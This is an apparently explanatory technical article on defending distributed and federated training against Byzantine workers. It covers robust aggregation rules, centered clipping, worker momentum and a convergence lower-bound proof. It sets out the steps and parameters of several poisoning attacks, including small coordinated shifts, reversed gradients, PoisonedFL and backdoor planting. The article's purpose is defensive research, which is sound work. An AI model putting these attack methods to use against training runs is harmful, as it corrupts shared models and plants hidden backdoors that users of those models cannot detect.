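# Centered clipping and worker momentum against attacks spread over many training rounds

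## Distributed training with untrusted workers

Centered clipping and worker momentum are two techniques for training a machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send false results. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, combined them to counter an attacker who keeps every false result small enough to pass for ordinary noise but pushes the model in the same direction every round. Centered clipping limits how far any one computer can move the model in a single round. Worker momentum smooths each computer's results over time, so that a steady push stands out from random error.

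In a company's data centre, all the machines have one owner and most failures are accidents. Workers in other settings are harder to trust. In federated learning, phones or other devices train a shared model on data that never leaves them. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) lists cheap hardware, corrupted data and deliberate attack among the causes of bad updates. Open groups also pre-train language models over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model whose training anyone could join. About 20 participants trained it, each with eight high-end GPUs, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-day run on 330 contributed machines, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Covenant screens participants with a validation mechanism, and Agora checks the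 software of each machine that asks to join.

### One round of training

The standard set-up has one server and n workers. Agora has no central server on the training path, so it fits this set-up only loosely. A worker is any machine that computes updates for the shared model, such as a GPU in a rack or a phone. The model's parameters are a long list of numbers, x. Training adjusts x to lower a loss function f(x), which measures how badly the model performs with those parameters.

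At the start of a round the server sends the current x to every worker. Each worker draws a small random sample of training data, called a mini-batch, and computes the gradient of the loss on that sample. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The workers send their vectors back, and the server merges them with an aggregation rule, AGG, and takes a step of size η in the opposite direction:

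x ← x − η · AGG(m₁, …, mₙ)

Here mᵢ is the message from worker i. Ordinary distributed training uses the plain average for AGG and repeats the round T times.

A mini-batch is only a sample, so an honest worker's gradient gᵢ(x) equals the true gradient ∇f(x) plus noise. The usual theory assumes that this stochastic gradient is unbiased, meaning that the noise averages to zero, and that its variance is at most σ²:

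E‖gᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ σ²

E stands for the expected value and ‖·‖ for the length of a vector, so σ² bounds the average squared distance between what an honest worker sends and what it would send with unlimited data. Larger mini-batches reduce σ² because averaging over b independent examples divides the variance by b. σ² matters here because an attacker can hide harmful updates within the normal variation among honest workers.

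Two more constants describe the shape of the loss. A function is L-smooth if ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. In plain terms, the slope cannot change abruptly, so a short enough step against the gradient does lower the loss. A function is μ-strongly convex if it curves upward everywhere at least as much as a parabola with curvature μ:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖y − x‖²

Such a function is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a small μ means a shallow bowl. The loss of a neural network does not have this shape, and finding its lowest point can be computationally intractable. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, therefore settle, as most of the field does, for a point where the slope is nearly zero, meaning an x with E‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ε for some small ε. Strong convexity is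 still useful for negative results, because a method that fails on a strongly convex function fails even in an easy case.

### What the attacker may do

At least (1 − δ)n of the workers are honest and follow the protocol. The rest, at most a fraction δ, are Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that may behave arbitrarily. They may send anything, through malice or malfunction. The server is reliable. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that Byzantine workers have access to everything the honest workers compute in the round, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, add that they know the aggregation rule and can coordinate. Few real attackers have this much information, but a guarantee against such an attacker also covers weaker ones, as well as crashed processes and faulty memory.

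Karimireddy and colleagues place one restriction on the attacker, which is that the set of Byzantine workers must stay the same throughout training. They need this because a worker's past behavior is informative only if the same party controls that worker from one round to the next. If a different group could turn Byzantine each round, their impossibility result for methods without memory would extend to every method. They acknowledge that an attacker might impersonate other workers or register many false ones, and they suggest registering all participants in advance. The assumption is harder to satisfy in an open run with hundreds of arrivals and departures. The basic theory also assumes that all honest workers sample from the same data, so their true gradients are the same and their messages differ only because of noise.

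### From the average to the middle

If three workers training a one-parameter model send honest gradients of −1, 1 and 3, the average is 1. If the second worker is Byzantine and sends −32 instead, the average falls to −10, and the server takes a large step in the wrong direction. The attacker could produce any other average U by sending 3U − 2. Blanchard and colleagues prove the general version: if the server uses any weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single worker that has the other messages can choose its own to make the sum equal any vector.

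The median of −32, −1 and 3 is −1. That is still wrong, but the attacker can no longer push the result outside the range of the honest values. Several standard rules carry this idea over to vectors:

- The coordinate-wise median, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse, takes the ordinary median of the messages separately for each parameter.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the largest and of the smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
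- The geometric median is the point whose total distance to all the messages is smallest.
- Krum gives each message a score, the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours, and outputs the message with the lowest score.

Krum scores each message using only its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f = δn is the number of Byzantine workers. Without that limit, colluding workers could shift the centre of all the messages by sending some very distant ones, and another Byzantine worker could then send a message at the shifted centre, which Krum would select.

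All four rules pick out the middle of the messages, which may not be the mean. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which an odd number of honest workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the coordinate-wise median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many workers there are and even with no attacker present. The trimmed mean largely avoids this problem because it still averages most of the messages.

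### Momentum, at the worker or at the server

Momentum is a running average of gradients, and optimizers used it long before anyone considered it as a defence. Starting from m = 0, the update in each round is

m ← αg + (1 − α)m

where g is the newest gradient. Many papers write β for 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the newest gradient gets weight 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on, which amounts to averaging over roughly the last 1/α = 10 gradients.

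Farhadkhani and colleagues distinguish worker momentum from server momentum by who computes the running average. With worker momentum, each honest worker keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends this average, m, to the server in place of the raw gradient. With server momentum, the workers send raw gradients, and the server aggregates them and then keeps a running average of the results. The order of these steps makes no difference if AGG is the plain average, since an average of running averages equals the running average of the averages, but it matters if AGG is a median or Krum. Server momentum smooths a sequence in which the workers' contributions have already been merged, so the server cannot use it to detect that one worker has pushed in the same direction for a thousand rounds.

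### How good one round can be

Withstanding a few wild messages is a weak standard. A rule that always outputs zero withstands everything and trains nothing. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore measure a rule by its distance from the answer the server would want, the average of the honest messages. Suppose that the fraction of Byzantine workers is δ ≤ δmax ≤ 0.5, that the honest messages are independent, and that any two honest workers i and j, fixed in advance, satisfy

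E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ρ²

Write x̄ for the honest average and x̂ for the output of the rule. The rule is a (δmax, c)-robust aggregator if

E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ cδρ²

δmax is the largest Byzantine fraction the rule can handle, and c sets the quality of its output. The honest spread, ρ², depends on what the workers send. For raw gradients from the same data, ρ² is at most 2σ², because the noise variances of two independent workers add.

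When there are no Byzantine workers, the definition requires the exact average, which the median does not return in the ±1 example. When the honest messages have no spread, they are identical and form a majority, so the exact average can again be recovered. Between these cases, the permitted error is proportional to both δ and ρ². *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020, later revised) also requires the rule to work without being given ρ², because the spread changes during training while δ stays fixed.

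A newer definition, from *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), does not use probabilities. It calls a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any choice of n − f of them as the honest group, the squared distance between the output and that group's average is at most κ times the group's variance. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, describe this as the currently accepted definition. No rule can achieve a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is one third for 5 Byzantine workers out of 25. This lower limit shrinks towards zero as f becomes small. The guarantee that Allouah and colleagues derive for the trimmed mean shrinks with it, but their guarantees for Krum and the two medians do not.

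Under the 2021 definition, an error of order δρ² is also unavoidable in a single round. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this with two scenarios that the server cannot tell apart. In both, each message is a single number. In the all-honest scenario, every worker independently sends the large value ρ/√δ with probability δ/2 and sends 0 otherwise. The expected squared difference between two such messages stays below ρ², as the definition requires. In the attacked scenario, every honest worker sends 0. The Byzantine workers randomly draw a count from the distribution of large values in the all-honest scenario and send that many large values, up to their limit of δn.

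The all-honest scenario produces δn/2 large values on average, so by Markov's inequality it produces more than δn of them at most half the time. The rest of the time, the server receives the same collection of numbers in both scenarios, so its output cannot depend on whether the large values are genuine, which makes the true mean ρ√δ/2, or fabricated, which makes the honest mean 0. The squared gap between these means is δρ²/4, and any output must miss at least one of them by at least half the gap.

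With 100 workers, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the server might receive 95 zeros and five copies of 3.16. The average over honest workers is 0.158 if everyone is honest and 0 if the five are Byzantine. Adding workers does not help, because the gap between these averages does not depend on n. At δ = 1/2, the gap has no upper limit. If half the workers send a and half send b, the server cannot tell which half is honest, and a and b can be arbitrarily far apart.

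### A bound on each round is not enough

A good rule thus limits the error in each round, but training takes thousands of rounds, and the errors can still all point the same way. In the three-worker example, an attacker who always sends a low number makes the median return the smaller of the two honest values every time. When the honest values are −1 and 3, a message of −1.1 has the same effect as −32 but looks like an ordinary noisy gradient. The resulting bias accumulates over many rounds, unlike honest noise, which largely cancels.

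Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any method that ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds can have an error floor, which remains however long training runs. The one-round limit scales with ρ², though, so honest workers can lower it by making their messages less noisy. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, find that for (f, κ)-robust rules in general, gradient noise causes an unavoidable error floor when workers send raw gradients, and that worker momentum removes that part of the error.

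## How small aligned errors add up over many rounds

Mini-batch noise scatters honest workers' messages around the true gradient. A server that looks for outliers has no basis for rejecting a false message that stays within this scatter.

In a model with many parameters, a false message can be far from the true gradient and still lie within the scatter of honest messages. Let σⱼ be the standard deviation of the honest values for parameter j. Variances add up over the parameters, so a typical honest message lies about σ = √(Σσⱼ²) from the true gradient. A false message that adds zσⱼ to each entry j of the true gradient lies at distance zσ. With z = 0.25, it is four times closer to the true gradient than a typical honest message. It is also closer to the honest messages than they typically are to each other. The expected squared distance between two honest messages is 2σ², while between the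 false message and an honest one it is (1 + z²)σ², or about 1.06σ². The honest errors are larger, but they point in a new random direction every round, while the attacker can keep the same direction throughout.

### A bowl and a flat stretch

A model with one parameter and the loss f(x) = μx²/2 shows how much this matters. The gradient is μx and the lowest point is x = 0. Suppose that the attack adds a steady average bias b to the aggregated update, so that each round computes, apart from noise,

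x ← x − η(μx + b)

The model settles where μx + b = 0, which is at x = −b/μ, and the loss there exceeds the minimum by b²/(2μ). Neither expression depends on the step size η, so smaller steps reduce the jitter from honest noise but don't bring the model's resting point closer to the minimum. When μ is smaller, the model settles further away, because it must move further before the slope balances the bias. The error floor that Karimireddy and colleagues prove for methods without memory also grows in proportion to 1/μ.

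With 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and σ = 1, the plain average has a bias of b = 0.05 if each Byzantine worker sends the honest mean plus 0.25. With μ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, this bias moves the resting point to −0.5, and a model that starts at 0 covers half that distance in 69 rounds. Honest noise makes the model vary around the new resting point with a standard deviation of only about 0.16.

On a flat stretch of the loss, where μ is practically zero, the gradient does not correct the drift, so the model drifts by ηb = 0.005 per round. After 1,000 rounds it has drifted by 5, while honest noise has typically moved it by 0.7. The drift grows with the number of rounds T and the random movement only with √T, so even a tiny bias eventually dominates, in this example after 20 rounds.

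If the bias instead alternates between +b and −b, every second round on the flat stretch cancels the one before, and the model stays within 0.005 of its course. In the bowl, the model swings about 0.0025 to either side of the minimum, roughly 200 times closer than under the steady bias. The error in each round is the same size in both cases. An attack is time-coupled if its small perturbations line up across rounds, as they do under the steady bias, so that their effect accumulates.

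### Shifting the mean by a fraction of a standard deviation

The best-known attack of this kind comes from Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*. All Byzantine workers send the same vector, which is the honest mean ḡ shifted by z standard deviations in every entry:

mⱼ = ḡⱼ + zσⱼ

The shift can equally well be negative. When all workers sample from the same data, the attacker can estimate the mean and the standard deviations from its own workers' gradients, without seeing the honest messages.

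The attacker wants the largest z at which the false value still becomes the median. A majority of n workers is ⌊n/2 + 1⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. With f Byzantine workers, the attacker therefore needs s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f honest workers whose values happen to lie even further out. If honest values follow a normal distribution, the limit for z is given by

Φ(z) = (n − f − s)/(n − f)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. For 25 workers, the formula gives:

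| Byzantine workers | Honest workers needed further out | Φ(z) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 2 | 12/14 = 0.86 | 1.07 |

With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, about 12 honest values lie below the false value and 8 lie above it. The five false copies take places 13 to 17 in the sorted list, and the median is the value in place 13, so a fifth of the workers can set it. The median's bias is 0.25σⱼ, five times the bias of the plain average, and in the bowl above the resting point would move to −2.5 instead of −0.5.

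This version of the formula counts only honest workers in the denominator. Karimireddy and colleagues use it, as do Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*. The first version of *A Little Is Enough* divides by all n workers, which gives larger shifts. With 24 Byzantine workers among 50, the shift is 1.75 instead of 1.43.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 workers on two image-classification tasks, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The workers sent locally trained parameters instead of gradients. To measure the damage from the shift alone, they first had every worker apply it and used no defence. A shift of half a standard deviation lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST. A shift of one and a half standard deviations lowered it to 17.5% on CIFAR-10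 and 77.8% on MNIST.

They then made 20% of the workers Byzantine and shifted the CIFAR-10 parameters by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. These must be relative losses, since the model's accuracy never exceeded 59.6%. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select some of the messages and then takes their trimmed mean. Even when only 5% of the workers were Byzantine, accuracy under Krum fell by a third.

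The undefended average did best because it dilutes the false messages with all the honest ones. Krum outputs a single message undiluted, and its scoring favors the false messages because they are identical, so the distance between them is zero. Bulyan's first stage can keep all ten Byzantine workers while discarding twenty honest ones, which raises the Byzantine share from a fifth to almost a third. A server still cannot go back to averaging, because the attacker can have one worker send an extreme message.

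These losses come from a stronger attack than the formula recommends. For ten Byzantine workers among 51, even the first version of the formula, which gives the larger shift, sets z at about 0.49, while Baruch and colleagues used z = 1. The defences still accept the false messages because, at z = 1, a false message is on average no further from an honest one than two honest messages are from each other. The published version of *A Little Is Enough* reports that colluding workers making up less than 25% of the total reduced accuracy by 50% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100.

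Small shifts can also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input carries a certain mark. With 12 Byzantine workers and shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations, the CIFAR-10 model misclassified more than 80% of marked images under each of the three defences. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 59.6% to between 51.9% and 55.6%, a drop the server's operator might not notice without a reference run.

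### Sending the honest mean backwards

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) uses a different direction for the false messages. In its attack, inner-product manipulation, every Byzantine worker sends −εḡ, where ḡ is the honest mean and ε is a positive scale factor. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses both attacks as the honest mean plus ζ times an attack vector. This vector is minus the standard deviations for *A Little Is Enough* and minus the honest mean for inner-product manipulation, so ε = 0.1 corresponds to ζ = 1.1.

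The name refers to a condition for progress. A small step lowers the loss only if the aggregated update points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, which means that their inner product is positive:

⟨∇f(x), AGG(m₁, …, mₙ)⟩ > 0

Robust rules typically guarantee that their output lies within a certain distance of the honest mean. Near a minimum, the true gradient may be shorter than that distance, so the output can satisfy the guarantee and still produce a step that increases the loss.

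Plain averaging works well when ε is small. With 11 Byzantine workers among 25 and ε = 0.1, the average is (14 − 1.1)/25 = 0.52 times the honest mean, so the model moves in the right direction with steps about half the normal length. The attacker would need ε above 14/11, or about 1.27, to reverse the average.

The median, by contrast, almost always returns the false value −0.1ḡⱼ, which moves the model slowly uphill. Late in training, the noise in a single entry is usually much larger than the mean, so an honest value is about equally likely to fall above or below −0.1ḡⱼ. This puts the eleven false copies together in the middle of the sorted list. They miss place 13, the median, only if fewer than 2 or more than 12 of the 14 honest values lie below them, and the chance of that is about 0.2%.

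Xie, Koyejo and Gupta prove a related result for larger false values. With 13 honest and 12 Byzantine workers, the attacker can place all its values beyond the honest ones, in the direction opposite to the mean gradient. The median is then the most extreme honest value in that direction. If each entry has standard deviation σ, the median's expected value has the wrong sign whenever the mean gradient is smaller than σ/√12, or 0.29σ. The gradient in the one-parameter bowl shrinks as the model approaches the minimum, so the attack pushes the model outward whenever it comes within 0.29σ/μ of the minimum.

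A small example from the same paper shows why Krum fails. Six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.22, and three Byzantine workers each send −0.1. With nine messages, three of them Byzantine, each Krum score covers a message's four nearest neighbours. For a false message, these are the two identical copies, at distance zero, and the honest values 0 and 0.02, which gives a score of 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum outputs −0.1.

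On CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta made 12 workers Byzantine when testing the median and 11 when testing Krum. In their training curves, the median failed at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, and it made no progress even at ε = 0, when the Byzantine workers sent only zeros. Krum failed at small values of ε and at ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10. Blanchard and colleagues had earlier tested Krum against a very long reversed gradient, which it handles easily.

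The attack needs many Byzantine workers. Özfatura and colleagues point out that with only a few, the aggregated update usually remains a shortened version of the right one. Karimireddy and colleagues used 11 Byzantine workers out of 25 in their tests to strengthen the attack. A server that compares angles instead of distances could also spot a message that points straight backwards. *A Little Is Enough* is harder to spot this way because its shift is often nearly perpendicular to the honest update.

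### Evidence that alignment does the damage

These accuracy losses alone don't show that accumulation is the cause, since a rule could also fail because its error in each round is too large. Özfatura and colleagues ran the *A Little Is Enough* attack on CIFAR-10 for 6,250 rounds and compared the direction of each perturbation with the next, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite). The average was 0.94 without momentum, 0.995 with worker momentum at β = 0.9, and 0.999 at β = 0.99.

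Part of this alignment follows from how the attack works. Each perturbation is a multiple of the vector of standard deviations, which has no negative entries, so two perturbations can never point in opposing directions. The standard deviations also change slowly during training, so the direction stays nearly constant without any planning by the attacker. Worker momentum makes the direction steadier still, but it also reduces the spread among honest workers' updates and therefore the size of each perturbation.

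A cosine of 0.94 between neighbouring rounds does not show how much the alignment contributes to the damage. Özfatura and colleagues tested this more directly by flipping the sign of the perturbation every round. They used the trimmed mean, which the ordinary attack is known to defeat, and training converged normally. They changed only the sign of the perturbation and kept the formula for its size, so a large error in each round cannot explain the damage from the ordinary attack. The test covers one attack and one aggregation rule, but its result matches what the one-parameter example predicts. Özfatura and colleagues went on to design an attack that keeps its direction steady and is aimed at the centre of centered clipping.

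Further evidence comes from attacks that lose their alignment during training. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) measured how often the entries of a false update changed sign from one round to the next, again with the trimmed mean as the defence. Random signs would change in half the entries. The Fang attack recomputes its false updates every round to push the aggregate as far off course as possible. In roughly the first 1,000 rounds on MNIST, about 10% of its signs changed per round and the model's error was high. Later the rate rose above 40%, the pushes began to cancel, and the model recovered while the attack was still running. MPAF, which pulls the model towards a random set of parameters, changed more than 35% of its signs per round throughout.

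### One random direction for the whole run

Xie, Fang and Gong use this accumulation in an attack called PoisonedFL. Before training, the attacker picks a random sign, plus or minus, for each parameter. In every round, all the fake workers push each parameter in the direction of its sign. The attacker can ignore the loss when choosing the signs, because a trained model stops working if it moves far enough in almost any random direction.

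The attacker changes only the size of the push, scaling it to the model's most recent movement. The attacker also checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the past 50 rounds. If it has not, the server is probably filtering out the false updates, so the attacker makes them smaller. The attacker needs only the global model, which the server sends to every participant, and does not need the honest workers' data or updates or any knowledge of the defence.

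The tests used 1,200 honest workers and 240 fake ones, so the Byzantine fraction δ was about 0.17. In each round the server sampled 10% of all workers. The five datasets were MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, FEMNIST (handwritten characters) and Purchase (shopping records). PoisonedFL was tested against eight defences and the plain average on each dataset, and in 29 of the 45 combinations it reduced the model to nearly random guessing or worse. With the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, for example, the error rose from 34.7% to 90.0%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. The mildest result was an increase from 12.3% to 28.1%, for a defence called FLAME on Purchase.

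In the 40 combinations with a defence, PoisonedFL did more damage than all seven older attacks in 32, although five of the seven had access to every honest worker's update. One of them, *A Little Is Enough*, had almost no effect, raising the error for the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 from 34.7% to only 35.2%. Xie, Fang and Gong attribute the weakness of older attacks to self-cancellation. This fits the two attacks whose sign changes they counted, but it explains *A Little Is Enough* poorly, because Özfatura and colleagues found that attack's perturbations to be almost perfectly aligned. Its push was probably too small. A typical round included 24 fake workers among 144, for which the formula with honest workers in the denominator allows a shift of only 0.23 standard deviations. An attacker needs a steady direction and a large enough push each round to outweigh the correction from honest gradients,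 and PoisonedFL adjusts the size of its push during the run.

The eight defences did not include centered clipping with worker momentum. The closest was Norm Bound, which shortens every update that exceeds a given length. With Norm Bound, the model's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 35.0% to 90.0% under attack. Norm Bound limits the size of each update but does not track a worker's updates across rounds. FLDetector does compare them across rounds, but it looks for inconsistency, and PoisonedFL is designed to keep malicious updates consistent.

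## Why rules that ignore each worker's past cannot converge

The attacks described so far defeat particular rules. Theorem II of Karimireddy and colleagues shows that no method can withstand all attacks if it ignores who sent what in earlier rounds, because an attacker can hide in ordinary gradient noise and keep the method away from the minimum.

### Memoryless and permutation-invariant methods

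The messages in a training run can be arranged in a table with one row per round and one column per worker. A method is permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when the entries within each row are shuffled, even if each row is shuffled differently. A memoryless rule uses only the current row. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum are memoryless, and they are also permutation-invariant because they treat all the messages in a row alike. A rule that always gives worker 1 double weight is memoryless but not permutation-invariant.

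A method can also use messages from earlier rounds and still be permutation-invariant. Suppose three workers send 0, 0 and 3 in one round and 0, 3 and 0 in the next. A server that takes the median of each round and then averages the two medians, as in server momentum, gets 0. It still gets 0 if the last two workers swap their second-round messages. If each worker first averages its own two messages, as in worker momentum, the server receives 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and the median is 1.5. After the same swap, it receives 0, 0 and 3, and the median is 0, so with worker momentum the result depends on which worker sent which message.

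Theorem II applies to any permutation-invariant method, any curvature μ > 0 and any Byzantine fraction δ. If the number of workers satisfies δn ≥ 4(1 + log t), with the natural logarithm, there is a μ-strongly convex problem with gradient noise of variance at most σ² on which the method's output after t rounds satisfies

E[f(xₜ)] − f(x*) ≥ Ω(δσ²/μ)

Here x* is the minimum, and Ω(·) means at least some fixed constant times the expression in brackets.

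### Two problems that look the same

The one-round limit rests on the server being unable to tell whether a few large values are genuine or faked. The proof extends this argument to a whole training run, throughout which the faked values must pass as genuine. It compares two problems for a model with a single parameter.

In problem one, every worker is honest. The loss is f₁(x) = μx²/2 − Gx, with gradient μx − G and its minimum at x = G/μ. Each worker's stochastic gradient takes one of two values:

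g(x) = μx − σ/√δ̃ with probability δ̃, and g(x) = μx otherwise

The proof later sets the small probability δ̃ to δ/6. The rare value is far from the common one and contributes δ̃ · σ/√δ̃ = σ√δ̃ on average, so choosing G = σ√δ̃ makes the stochastic gradient unbiased. Its variance is σ²(1 − δ̃), which is within the permitted σ².

In problem two, the loss is f₂(x) = μx²/2, minimized at 0. The honest workers have no noise, so they always send μx. In each round, the Byzantine workers draw a count Cₜ from the distribution of the number of rare values in problem one. Then Cₜ of them, up to their limit of δn, send the rare value μx − σ/√δ̃, and the others send μx. As long as Cₜ is at most δn, the server receives the same collection of messages as in problem one, possibly in a different order.

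The remaining step is to show that Cₜ stays within the limit in every round. Cₜ is the number of successes in n independent trials with probability δ̃, so its average is δn/6, a sixth of the limit. A Chernoff bound, which restricts how often such a count can far exceed its average, gives for any γ ≥ 2

Pr[Cₜ > (1 + γ)δ̃n] ≤ exp(−γδ̃n/2)

Karimireddy and colleagues set γ to the larger of 2 and 2(1 + log T)/(δ̃n). The right-hand side is then at most 1/(eT), which is less than 1/(2T). The threshold (1 + γ)δ̃n is the larger of δn/2 and δn/6 + 2(1 + log T). Because 4(1 + log T) ≤ δn, the second is at most 2δn/3, so the threshold is below the limit of δn. The disguise therefore fails in any single round with probability at most 1/(2T), and in at least one of the T rounds with probability at most one half.

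A permutation-invariant method therefore gives the same output in both problems with probability at least one half. The two minima are G/μ apart, so this output is at least G/(2μ) from one of them. Allowing for the runs in which the disguise fails, the expected excess loss on the worse of the two problems is at least δσ²/(96μ). Karimireddy and colleagues give only the order of magnitude, written as δσ²/(6μ).

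The printed proof contains a few slips that do not affect the result. It has (1 + γ)δ̃n ≥ δn where the argument needs ≤. It gives the faked value as μx − σ/√δ, but the δ should be δ̃, as in problem one, or the server could recognize the fakes by their size. It also leaves out the factor μ in one formula for the honest gradient.

### Where each rule ends up

With μ = σ = 1 and δ = 0.2, the rare value is x − 5.48 and occurs with probability δ̃ = 1/30. The minimum is at 0.18 in problem one and at 0 in problem two.

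Where each rule settles depends on how it treats the rare values. The median and Krum ignore them and settle at 0, which is correct only in problem two. The plain average counts them in full and settles at 0.18, which is correct only in problem one. Centered clipping with a radius of 1 around the last aggregate counts them in part and settles near 0.03, which is not exactly right in either. Longer training does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often large messages arrive, and that rate is one in 30 in both problems.

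A record of which workers sent the large values would distinguish the two problems. In problem one, each worker sends a large value about once in 30 rounds. In problem two, the honest workers never send one, and the Byzantine workers, if they take turns, each send one about once in 6 rounds. These patterns are easy to tell apart after a few hundred rounds, provided that the attacker cannot take over different workers in every round. Worker momentum uses this difference.

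A server can also keep the record of each worker's past itself. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) propose SafeguardSGD, which adds up each worker's gradients over a window of rounds and permanently removes any worker whose sum is too far from the others. The threshold grows only at roughly the square root of the window's length, so a steady push eventually exceeds it.

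| Method | What it remembers | Does it tell workers apart? | Does Theorem II apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean or Krum on raw gradients | Nothing | No | Yes |
| The same rules with server momentum | Average of past aggregates | No | Yes |
| Centered clipping of raw gradients around the last aggregate | The last aggregate | No | Yes |
| Any of these rules with worker momentum | Average of each worker's gradients | Yes | No |
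| SafeguardSGD | Sum of each worker's gradients | Yes | No |

A method that uses each worker's past falls outside the theorem but still needs its own proof of convergence, because it could use that history badly.

### Small groups of workers

For δ = 0.2 and T = 1,000 rounds, the condition δn ≥ 4(1 + log T) requires 159 workers. Karimireddy and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 experiments with 25 workers, usually 5 of them Byzantine, for about 6,250 rounds. The theorem does not cover these experiments, because a run of that length would require 195 workers and because the loss of the neural network they train is not strongly convex.

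The Chernoff bound is loose, so the condition is stricter than necessary for the argument. With 25 workers, the exact probability of more than five rare large values in one round is about 0.00014, so the disguise lasts for 1,000 rounds with probability 87%. With a fixed number of workers, it eventually fails because problem one occasionally produces more large values than the attacker could have faked.

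A different pair of problems avoids this weakness. Both again have μ = σ = 1, with 20 honest and 5 Byzantine workers, and every honest worker sends either x − 1 or x + 1.

- In problem A, an honest worker sends x − 1 with probability 60%, which puts the minimum at 0.2. The Byzantine workers always send x + 1.
- In problem B, an honest worker sends x − 1 with probability 40%, which puts the minimum at −0.2. The Byzantine workers send x − 1 just often enough to make the total number of such messages follow the same distribution as in problem A.

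On average, the attacker in problem B has to raise the number of x − 1 messages from 8 to 12. Five Byzantine workers are always enough, because if the two distributions are paired quantile by quantile (median with median, and so on), the paired counts never differ by more than five. A permutation-invariant method therefore behaves identically in both problems for any number of rounds, and its expected excess loss is at least 0.02 in one of them. A server that kept a record of each worker could detect that 20 of the 25 behave alike and follow them.

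### An error floor, not divergence

Karimireddy and colleagues write in their abstract that coupled attacks eventually lead to divergence. Theorem II proves the weaker result that, for any fixed μ above zero, the excess loss has a floor. The proof does not show that the excess loss grows without limit as training continues.

The excess loss grows without bound only as μ approaches zero. In the example with σ = 1 and δ = 0.2, reducing μ from 1 to 0.01 increases the distance between the minima of problems one and two from 0.18 to 18, and raises the excess loss halfway between them from 0.004 to 0.4.

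Halfway between the two minima, however, the slope of the loss is G/2, or 0.09, for any value of μ. Theorists who study neural networks usually aim for a small squared gradient, and by that measure the same two problems give a floor of δσ²/48, which also does not depend on μ.

Both versions of the floor are proportional to σ², so lowering them a hundredfold with larger mini-batches takes a hundred times as many examples per worker per round. Allen-Zhu and colleagues observe that many defences that keep no record of each worker depend on an almost exact gradient in every round. Getting one takes a lot of computation, whereas averaging over past rounds reduces noise without computing more gradients.

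### A permutation-invariant method that does converge

*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) summarizes the theorem as showing that permutation-invariant algorithms cannot provably converge to any predefined accuracy when Byzantine workers are present. This summary omits the important condition that the noise must persist.

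*Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) describes Byz-VR-MARINA, a method that keeps no record of individual workers yet can reach any accuracy when all honest workers have the same data. In most rounds, each worker computes the gradient of one mini-batch at both the new and the previous parameters, adds the difference to the server's last aggregate, and sends the result. With probability p in each round, all the workers instead send the exact gradient over their whole dataset. The server combines the messages with a robust rule in either case.

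As training settles down, the steps become shorter and the new parameters lie closer to the previous ones. The difference between the two gradients shrinks, and so does its noise. The spread among honest messages therefore falls towards zero, leaving the attacker less and less room to hide. After K steps, the guarantee for workers with identical data is

E‖∇f(x̂)‖² ≤ 2Φ₀/(γ(K + 1))

Here x̂ is a randomly chosen point from the run, γ is the step size and Φ₀ measures the initial error. The right-hand side goes to zero as K grows, so there is no error floor.

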